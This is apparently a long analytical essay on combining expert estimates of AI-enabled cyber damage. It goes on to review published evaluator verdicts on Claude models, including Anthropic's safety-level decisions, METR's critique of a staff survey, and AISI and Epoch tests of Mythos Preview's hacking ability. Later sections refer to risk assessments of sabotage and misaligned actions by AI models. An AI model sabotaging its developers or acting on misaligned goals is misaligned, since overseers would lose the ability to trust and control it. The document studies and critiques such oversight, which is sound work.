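The team turned each expert's answers into probability distributions. A computer then picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal probability. It drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a single distribution for expected yearly damage.

This is an equal-weight linear pool. If F₁(x) is the first expert's probability that expected yearly damage is at most x, and so on for the others, the simulation approaches

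F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F₉(x)] / 9.

Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture, and its mean is the average of the nine experts' means. The simulation never combines one expert's number of attackers with another's probability of success, so it pools whole risk models instead of separate factors.

Suppose an attack has two successive steps. Expert A gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and expert B gives 0.1 and 0.5. They disagree about which step is hard, but both conclude that the attack succeeds with probability 0.05. Averaging their answers for each step gives 0.3 for both steps and 0.09 for the whole attack, nearly twice either expert's estimate. Using intervals for each step also loses their agreement, because both intervals run from 0.1 to 0.5 and the product could be anything from 0.01 to 0.25.

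The table compares this panel with one in which A gives 0.5 to both steps and B gives 0.1 to both.

| Method | A: 0.5 and 0.1; B: 0.1 and 0.5 | A: 0.5 and 0.5; B: 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each expert's whole model | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.25 and 0.01 |
| Average the whole models | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Average each step, then multiply | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Give each step an interval, then multiply | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.25 |

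The experts on one panel agree completely about the attack and those on the other disagree by a factor of 25, yet the step-by-step methods give identical results for both panels. These methods leave out the covariance between the experts' answers, which is −0.04 in the first panel and +0.04 in the second. Adding the covariance to 0.09 gives the correct averages of 0.05 and 0.13.

The error can grow with the number of steps. If A gives each of six steps a 90% chance of success and B gives each 50%, their overall probabilities average 27%, but averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 12%. So when some experts think attackers will do well at everything and others think they will do badly, step-by-step averages understate the risk.

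Averaging step by step can also change a decision. A company that buys extra protection only when an attack's chance of success exceeds 7% would buy it based on the step-by-step average of 9%, even though both experts in the first panel put the chance at 5%. A set of probabilities for a chain of steps should therefore contain whole models. Averages of those models give the right probability for the whole attack, although they can still imply links between steps that no expert believes in, as with the two safeguards in the discussion of Stewart and Ojea Quintana's proposal.

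### Where the nine disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success. For the quantities, disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty about what an AI's ability to solve the hardest tasks implies for actual attacks. Another explanation they give is that probabilities cannot exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its success rate, whereas the number of attackers could grow tenfold.

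The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation between width and distance varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently allowed for the possibility that their colleagues were right, while others were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed.

I wouldn't read too much into these correlations. An expert who always gave a range of 50% either side of their estimate would give wider ranges for larger estimates. Larger estimates also tend to be further from the average, so some correlation could arise without any humility. An expert with good private evidence *should* give a narrow range, even far from the group. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the correlations don't show who was accurate, since all nine experts could be far from the truth.

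Some answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. An equal-weight pool limits each expert's influence to one ninth, but in a set, a mistaken estimate determines one end of the range if it is the highest or lowest. Making experts defend their numbers, as the nuclear regulators do, is useful whichever report the panel chooses.

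The pooled distribution had such a long upper tail that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. Someone who reads only the mean therefore gets a figure that, under the pooled distribution, has a more than 75% probability of being too high. The mean can still be the right figure for a decision, since an expected loss should include rare but enormous losses, but such a long tail raises the question of where it came from.

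### What a mixture hides

A long tail can mean that every expert sees a small chance of enormous damage, or that one expert is sure of it. On one imaginary panel of nine, every expert gives an 8/9 chance that expected yearly damage is $1 billion and a 1/9 chance that it is $20 billion. On another, eight experts are certain that it is $1 billion and one is certain that it is $20 billion.

| | All nine unsure | One dissenter |
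|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Mixture's probability of more than $10 billion | 11% | 11% |
| Individual experts' means | All $3.1 billion | $1 billion to $20 billion |
| Individual probabilities of more than $10 billion | All 11% | 0% to 100% |

The two panels have identical mixtures, so any statistic calculated from the mixture is the same for both, but their sets of expert distributions are very different. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion a year and prevents all the damage. A government that uses the mean won't buy it with either panel. A government that uses maxmin over the experts' distributions won't buy it with the unsure panel but will with the panel that has a dissenter, because the worst expected loss without the safeguard is then $20 billion.

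A report could distinguish the unsure panel from the panel with a dissenter without publishing individual answers. The variance of a mixture is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. The variance of the means is zero for the unsure panel, and the experts' own variances are zero for the panel with a dissenter. Publishing both terms would show how much of the spread is disagreement, though not who disagrees or in which direction.

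The mixture does have a practical advantage. It gives a single probability that yearly damage will exceed a certain amount, which is the kind of claim Murray and colleagues want their method to support. A regulator can compare that probability with a fixed limit. If the nine experts' distributions are kept separate, the regulator has nine probabilities and needs a further rule for judging them against the limit.

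Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, use a mixture to estimate how well a company's defenses stop attacks on known software flaws. They write that in their pool "expert disagreement is preserved rather than averaged away". A mixture does preserve the spread of the experts' estimates, but as the two panels show, it doesn't distinguish disagreement among experts from doubt they share.

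Shaffer and Voicu carry forward only the lowest of four numbers: the mean and median of the pool, each calculated with and without weights for expertise. This is much less cautious than maxmin, which uses the most pessimistic estimate. Suppose seven equally qualified experts think a defense stops 80% of attacks and one thinks it stops 20%. The mean is 72.5% and the median is 80%, so Shaffer and Voicu's rule uses 72.5%, while maxmin uses 20%. If a flaw has a 10% chance of being exploited, the remaining risk is 2.75% under their rule and 8% under maxmin.

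### Experts played by an AI model

To estimate the other eight scenarios, SaferAI's team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The team also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine humans. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

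Multiplying the factors compounds gaps of that size. If two of the three quantities are 70% lower, the total is about 11 times lower, because 1 / (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 11. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk were much higher than the simulated experts' estimates, possibly more than ten times higher. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but since only simulated experts estimated the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues think those totals may be too low.

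The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because the same model generated all five. Oddly, they sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks.

For two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, their answers even implied that the AI systems of 2025 *reduced* expected damage. Part of the explanation they gave was that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. Another part is purely statistical. The study fits a distribution to each quantity whose mean is

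(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the best guess and a and b are the lower and upper limits. If m is 1 and the limits are 0 and 20, the mean is 4. With the same best guess but limits of 0.5 and 2, the mean is only about 1.1. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, so expected damage could fall even where their best guess did not. A report that prints only the mean can't show that this happened.

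SaferAI sensibly kept the human and simulated estimates apart, because an equal-weight pool of both would depend on how many simulated experts someone chose to create. Five simulated experts alongside nine humans would have 36% of the weight, and 50 would have 85%. The convex hull doesn't depend on how many experts hold each view. This is usually a drawback, but it is an advantage here because 50 near-copies of one opinion would barely change the hull.

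The methodology paper averages the simulated experts' answers to each question into one estimate. If an analyst then multiplies those averages along the chain of steps, the result has the step-by-step error described above. It would be safer to carry each simulated expert's answers through the whole model, as the study did with the human experts' answers.

### Other proposals for a single distribution

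Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for a single distribution in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They want developers and governments to set limits as probabilities instead of phrases such as "meaningful uplift". They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables feeding into it. They see the goal of asking experts as producing a single probability distribution for the current state of expert opinion, which then goes into the network.

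They concede that experts often disagree about how severe theoretical threats are. Their proposal also allows weighting each expert by the expert's own confidence, treated as a number of past cases the expert has seen. Suppose one expert says 1% with the confidence of 100 cases and another says 20% with the confidence of 10. Pooling these imaginary cases gives 3 in 110, or 2.7%, compared with an equal-weight mean of 10.5%. SaferAI's correlations are a reason to be wary of weighting by confidence, because some of its experts seem not to have adjusted their confidence much when they disagreed with all the others.

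A network needs definite probabilities each time it runs, but one can run it once for each expert. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mention sets of probabilities as a clean way to represent uncertainty, but decide against them partly because the calculations can be demanding. That objection is fair for a network in which every variable has its own interval, but it doesn't apply to nine complete models. The study's simulation already picks one expert for each draw, so it only has to record which one.

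*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Murray, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, who did not settle whom to ask for estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough, and it is unclear whether superforecasters can judge how much a given AI capability helps with one technical step. Some participants distrusted simulated experts, but many wanted to test them because human experts are so scarce and expensive. It is also circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are, particularly if future models can tell what the answers are for.

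The workshop also did not resolve how to handle correlated factors. Most current risk models treat them as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and asking experts about every pair would add to an already exhausting task.

Participants broadly agreed that the field should expect to need several risk models instead of one. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do, but they also say that differences between the models are informative. They leave the questions of how to combine the models and how to communicate disagreement between them to future research.

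### Nine curves on one chart

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and seeing whether they are rising or falling. Such comparisons are often possible without deciding which expert to believe. In a model that multiplies its factors, a defense that halves the probability of success halves total damage for every expert. If the experts agree that one defense halves that probability and another cuts it by a quarter at the same cost, they will all rank the first higher, even if their totals differ twentyfold. Shaffer and Voicu found similar stability in their own model, where the five most valuable repairs stayed the same across 1,000 random draws of how well the defenses worked.

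The totals matter again when someone has to decide whether a defense is worth buying at all, or whether a model is too dangerous to release. For those decisions, SaferAI could plot the nine experts' curves next to the pooled one, labeled with letters instead of names. Each curve would show one expert's probability that expected yearly damage exceeds any given amount. Readers could then see whether one expert produced the long tail, and trace that expert's curve back to the factor responsible and the reasons the expert gave.

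With the nine curves, readers could also apply maxmin or their own weights, and those who prefer the pooled curve could compute it by averaging the nine.

The risk could still be higher than the highest curve. All nine experts filled in the same template, so an error in the template, such as a missing route to a successful attack, would affect every curve. The panel also includes only a minority of the specialists the team approached. If one specialist in ten held a much more alarming view, a random panel of nine would have a 39% chance of including nobody who held it.

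Separate curves would eventually let people check the experts individually, which they couldn't do with only the pooled curve. Ransomware does damage every year, unlike the catastrophes in the previous section, and Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the figures never showed it, that would be strong evidence against the model. The check would be rough, because victims hide attacks, published figures conflict, and the estimates assume an AI of a particular ability. But if damage stayed near $1 billion for several years while attackers had such an AI, that would count against the expert who was certain of $20 billion.

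## Evaluators' published verdicts on Claude models, 2025 and 2026

People who evaluate AI models rarely publish anything like separate curves for nine experts. Most of what they have published about Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is test scores and phrases such as "very low risk", which leaves few risk estimates to pool. A precaution taken in 2025 and two disputed claims from 2026 illustrate this.

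### Safeguards against a danger nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. The company's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added AI filters that block a narrow range of help with weapons, and tighter security against model theft. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

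Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the evidence only in general terms. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves steps where people get stuck. Good test results don't show that a model could get a novice past those steps. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but could not rule it out.

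That was enough for the stricter protections to apply under the policy. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that the protections covered any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, stayed under ASL-2, and the company ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4.

The decision resembles maxmin because Anthropic prepared for the worse of two possibilities. But it published no probabilities, so there was no set of probabilities whose worst member could determine the choice. Maximizing ordinary expected utility could have led to the same choice, because Anthropic expected the safeguards to add only moderate computing costs and block a small share of legitimate requests.

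Suppose a model with the dangerous capability causes an expected loss of 10 under ASL-2 and 1 under ASL-3, and the ASL-3 safeguards add a loss of 0.2 whether or not the model has the capability. If q is the probability that it does, the expected loss is 10q under ASL-2 and 0.2 + q under ASL-3, so ASL-3 is better whenever q is above about 2.2%. If evaluators' estimates of q ranged from 5% to 60%, every evaluator would favor ASL-3, and maxmin would be unnecessary.

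The choice of rule matters when safeguards are expensive. If they cost 4 instead of 0.2, they are worth adopting only when q is above about 44%. A company that used the midpoint of the evaluators' range, 32.5%, would not adopt them, but one that used maxmin would, because at 60% ASL-2 is worth −6 and ASL-3 is worth −4.6.

As the example also shows, the probability that triggers a safeguard under maxmin rises with the safeguard's cost. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, required a model to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold but did not specify how improbable the capability had to be, or whether that depended on the safeguard's cost.

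### What became of the policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because of cost. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met the ASL-3 requirements alone and at reasonable expense, but that the safeguards it had sketched for more dangerous models might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

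Anthropic also acknowledged a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had come out by the time such trials finished.

Precaution had worked well enough inside Anthropic. The company had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for doing so. When a company says it cannot rule something out, outsiders cannot tell whether the probability is 3% or 60%. A published range would at least have shown them which probabilities Anthropic considered plausible.

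Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards for models with this capability. For future dangers, Anthropic drops fixed lists of controls and instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then judged that the risk in that category had been higher than it had thought. Any risk estimate that assumed the filters worked during those months was therefore based on a false premise.

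### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument for it

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, in February 2026, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was "very low". Such automation could speed up research in a field like weapons or AI itself so much that it upsets the balance of power, or that dangerous AI systems emerge faster than anyone can control them.

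METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examined this conclusion. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

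The survey's lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who put the probability at 0.1% and one who put it at 49% would both have had to choose it. METR didn't see how such answers could support a verdict of "very low".

Five of the sixteen participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and afterward reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR objected to the count and expected Anthropic to correct it. The other fifteen put the probability below 50%. Since the last person's estimate could be anything from 0 to 100%, the average of all sixteen could be anywhere from 0 to about 53%.

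METR also worried about following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. One respondent might misread the question and answer too high, while another misreads it and answers too low. If the company questions only the first, it corrects one mistake and keeps the other, so the survey shows less risk than the staff believe there is. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

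The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had also found in its own experiments with software developers that people are poor at judging how AI affects their work.

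Two of METR's objections concerned the argument rather than the survey. The first was that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. The second was that Anthropic had assumed AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

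METR gave a separate verdict on each main claim.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
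| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but would likely have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed because of other evidence, mainly its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field.

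Neither an average nor an interval can record this kind of verdict. Anthropic and METR gave no numbers, but suppose "very low" means 0.1% to both, and that METR would have said 3% if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

| | Evidence in the Risk Report | All evidence by May |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| METR | 3% | 0.1% |
| Equal-weight mean | 1.55% | 0.1% |
| Interval | 0.1% to 3% | 0.1% only |

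If METR and Anthropic report only their May estimates, the mean and both ends of the interval are 0.1%, so neither summary shows the disagreement. To preserve it, each evaluator would have to report the estimate it would give based on each body of evidence.

A company deciding whether to release its next model would need the first column, because it won't yet have evidence from months of public use. In the earlier release example, full release is worth 3 − 100p and restricted release 1 − 15p. At 0.1%, everyone prefers full release. With estimates of 0.1% and 3%, a company that uses the mean still chooses full release, but one that uses maxmin chooses restricted release. Restricted release is worth at least 0.55, while full release could be worth 0. The form of the report could therefore have mattered in February, though it would not have in May.

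### Two verdicts from one body of evidence

METR's agreement is not a fully independent second vote for "very low", because much of what METR knew came from Anthropic. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's own research. Some of the material came from METR's work on Anthropic's separate report about sabotage by Opus 4.6. During that work, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the report and received an unredacted copy.

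Evaluators must share evidence to estimate the same risk on the same basis, but sharing makes their agreement less informative. Suppose two evaluators both start at 5%, and each then sees evidence that is five times as likely if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one. Each moves to about 1%. A reader combining their evidence should arrive at about 0.2% if the two pieces were separate and conditionally independent, but stay at about 1% if both evaluators saw the same evidence. A reader who mistakes shared evidence for independent evidence would therefore put the risk at about a fifth of what it should be.

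Statisticians have a simple formula for how much an average gains from evaluators whose errors are correlated. If n evaluators are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.8, two evaluators are worth about 1.1 independent ones and five are worth about 1.2. However many evaluators read the same file, they can never be worth more than 1.25.

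A set of risk estimates has the same weakness, as the forecasters' narrow range for the Mathematical Olympiad showed. The remedy is new evidence, such as METR's own measurements of how long a software task each Claude model can complete. Because of these measurements, METR's verdict did not rest only on Anthropic's file.

Independence also depends on whether the evaluator can publish what it finds. Anthropic still had a general right to veto publication of this review, though METR could tell people the review was under way. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR said it aimed to limit the company's control over future reviews to redactions. A veto right can bias the set of published reviews even if each one is honest, because the most critical reviews may never appear.

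### Different questions about Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, it gave access to a few major technology companies so that they could secure their software, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

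In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not check it. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would have taken a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

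The simulated network had no one defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether well-defended networks were at risk. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so the results also depended on that limit.

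In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates the two skills that Anthropic had announced together. For one, exploiting known flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

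The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code library curl, which people had already searched with several AI tools. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

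| Evaluator | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Is the model much better at finding and exploiting flaws? | Yes, at both |
| AISI | How often does it complete set attacks when nobody defends? | 73% of expert exercises, 3 of 10 network attacks |
| Epoch AI | How far ahead of the trend is it? | About 7 months at exploiting flaws, unclear at finding them |

These answers have no meaningful average, because one is a claim about improvement, one is a success rate and one is a number of months. AISI's two figures don't form an interval either, because they come from different tasks. Anthropic and Epoch both address whether the model improved greatly at each skill. They agree that it did at exploiting flaws, but Epoch was not persuaded that it did at finding them.

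Some of the apparent disagreement came from testing different versions. People who said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for an early version, and Epoch agrees that that version was very close to GPT-5.5. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version in May. It finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

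The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence on its own that the newer version was stronger. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. If one model with a 45% success rate made two sets of ten attempts, the two totals would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The result on the second network is better evidence. Evaluators who publish a success rate should therefore also publish the number of attempts and the exact model version.

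The verdicts on Mythos were not independent either. Epoch's index includes AISI's exercises and simulated networks, and a test that Anthropic built. Epoch notes that much of the model's lead came from big jumps on four tests, including AISI's networks and Anthropic's test. If AISI's networks are unrealistically easy, both AISI and Epoch will have overestimated Mythos.

None of the three estimated how likely the model was to cause serious damage, which would depend partly on who could get access to it and how quickly companies repaired flaws. Wiblin's "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* was the probability that people had overstated the model's abilities.

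Some decisions don't require a probability of damage. AISI's advice that organizations install updates promptly and control who can log in makes sense on any of these accounts. Choosing between a restricted and a public release is harder. Epoch judged that wide access would probably lead to more successful attacks unless people repaired flaws much faster, but a company would still have to weigh that danger against the benefit to defenders.

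### "Low", "very low" and "not negligible"

Anthropic's verdicts on catastrophic risk come closer to risk estimates, since they at least concern harm. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025 and assessed the risk from misaligned actions by that summer's models. *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) covered four categories of risk the following February. Anthropic (2026) had said on its policy page that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but the summary of the first one describes each risk with a phrase instead of a number.

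| What Anthropic assessed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Misaligned actions, models of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Sabotage, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon, February 2026 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misalignment, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
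| Misalignment in high-stakes settings, August 2026 | Low |

The phrases allow some comparisons, and Anthropic clearly thought Mythos Preview riskier than its earlier models. But a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would fit the phrase, as would one from 0.1% to 0.9%. The IPCC also uses words such as "likely", but it attaches a probability to each one. Without such a scale, two evaluators who both write "low" may disagree by a factor of a hundred.

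In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its description of the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a newer model. The summary had called the risk "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". If the labels had stood for specific probabilities, such as 2% and 0.1%, someone would probably have noticed the mismatch sooner.

A label can also change for more than one reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its label for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the reasoning quoted in blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thought its argument still implied "very low" but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain.

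Suppose an evaluator's best estimate stays at 0.1% while the plausible range grows from 0.05–0.2% to 0.05–2%. The label "very low" should change if it describes the top of the range, but not if it describes the best estimate. Anthropic's August verdict seems closer to describing the top of the range, so its label already accounts for the uncertainty. A regulator who read "low" as a best estimate and then added a margin for uncertainty would count the same uncertainty twice.

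thezvi agreed that "very low" would have been too confident, but rejected several steps in Anthropic's argument, including the claim that its eight routes to disaster cover the important possibilities. METR had likewise accepted a label while criticizing the case for it. A reader who collected only the labels would take both for plain agreement.

### What an evaluator would have to publish

None of the published verdicts on Claude discussed here gives a probability of harm. The survey option "<50%" and Wiblin's "50/50" concern other questions, and AISI's success rates and Epoch's confidence interval describe test performance. So there is no set of risk estimates for these models to report or average. More reviews of this kind won't produce one, because Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers to judge whether the information is adequate and the reasoning sound, list disagreements, and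 recommend ways to reduce risk, but doesn't require them to give a probability.

The February verdict on automated research, for example, does not include an estimate that other evaluators could combine with their own. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical one.

| | Anthropic's verdict | An estimate that others could pool |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A catastrophe, in the plain meaning of the word | At least a million deaths that would not have happened without research done by the model |
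| Time span | None in the summary | Two years from March 1, 2026 |
| Conditions | Opus 4.6, with the existing safeguards | The same, plus who has access and whether the safeguards work as described |
| Estimate | "Very low" | 0.1%, with a range of 0.01% to 1% |
| Evidence | Mainly a staff survey | A list of sources, with a second estimate that uses only public ones |

The evaluator should also say whether the range covers every probability that seems reasonable or only the most plausible ones.

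The conditions attached to a risk estimate are easy to overlook. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic distinguishes between the *marginal* risk that its models add to the risk from other companies' models and the *absolute* risk if every developer had similar models and practices. One evaluator may estimate the marginal risk at 0.01% and another may estimate the absolute risk at 1% without disagreeing.

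The event being estimated can be just as confusing. Anthropic defines sabotage as an AI model interfering with an organization's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and it focuses on cases that raise the probability of catastrophe by about half or more, such as from 2% to 3%. A 1% chance of sabotage with that effect would add only 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so it would make no sense to pool one person's probability of sabotage with another's probability of catastrophe.

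Evaluators might fairly object that a figure such as 0.1% suggests knowledge they don't have. That is a good reason to publish a wide range rather than only a term such as "very low." If the evaluator won't say how large "very low" could be, the company will have to choose a number itself, as economic modelers did for climate sensitivity. METR similarly recommended that the staff survey let respondents enter any percentage, or at least offer them an option below 1%.

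### Who gains from an extreme estimate

Once evaluators publish numbers, some will be tempted to exaggerate them. Suppose three evaluators assess the release in the earlier example. One reports a risk of 0.1% and another reports 1%. The third also believes the risk is 1% but wants the company to restrict the release, and the company will do so if the figure it uses is above about 2.35%.

| How the company uses the three estimates | What the third evaluator must report |
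|---|---|
| Maxmin | More than about 2.4% |
| Equal-weight mean | More than about 6% |
| Geometric pool | More than about 58% |
| Median | No figure is high enough |

Maxmin requires the smallest exaggeration, which would be hard to detect because 2.4% is an unremarkable estimate on this panel. The other two evaluators can't offset it by reporting lower estimates. High estimates have limited effect on the geometric pool, but one evaluator can pull it close to zero by reporting a tiny probability.

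An evaluator who favors release can also exploit maxmin, by exaggerating the danger of *not* releasing. With Mythos Preview, for example, someone could have claimed that every company without access would be breached by attackers using rival models. A company that applied maxmin to both options would have to take that claim as seriously as a warning about release.

Under a rule like Anthropic's in 2025, an evaluator can get stricter safeguards by saying that it can't rule the danger out, without giving a probability. That statement is easy to make and almost impossible to disprove, whereas an evaluator that reports a 20% risk has to defend that estimate against colleagues who say 1%.

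Developers have a motive to describe their models as very capable but not very dangerous. A dramatic claim about what a model can do may attract customers, and the skeptics suspected this motive with Mythos. A high estimate of catastrophic risk, however, would make a release harder to justify. The motive to play down risk could have biased the staff survey even if nobody intended it. Anthropic's current policy therefore asks for outside reviewers with reasons to be candid, and warns against teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

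Evaluators find it harder to exaggerate when they must give written reasons, as nuclear regulators require before they accept an estimate. Outside tests can check claims about a model's abilities. Within about two months of the Mythos announcement, AISI and Epoch had confirmed much of what Anthropic said about the model's ability to exploit software flaws, and Epoch had cast doubt on part of what Anthropic said about its ability to find them. No test can check so quickly whether 0.1% or 5% was the right probability of catastrophe, so an evaluator who wanted to exaggerate would do best to accept the test results and inflate the probabilities of the steps between those abilities and a catastrophe.
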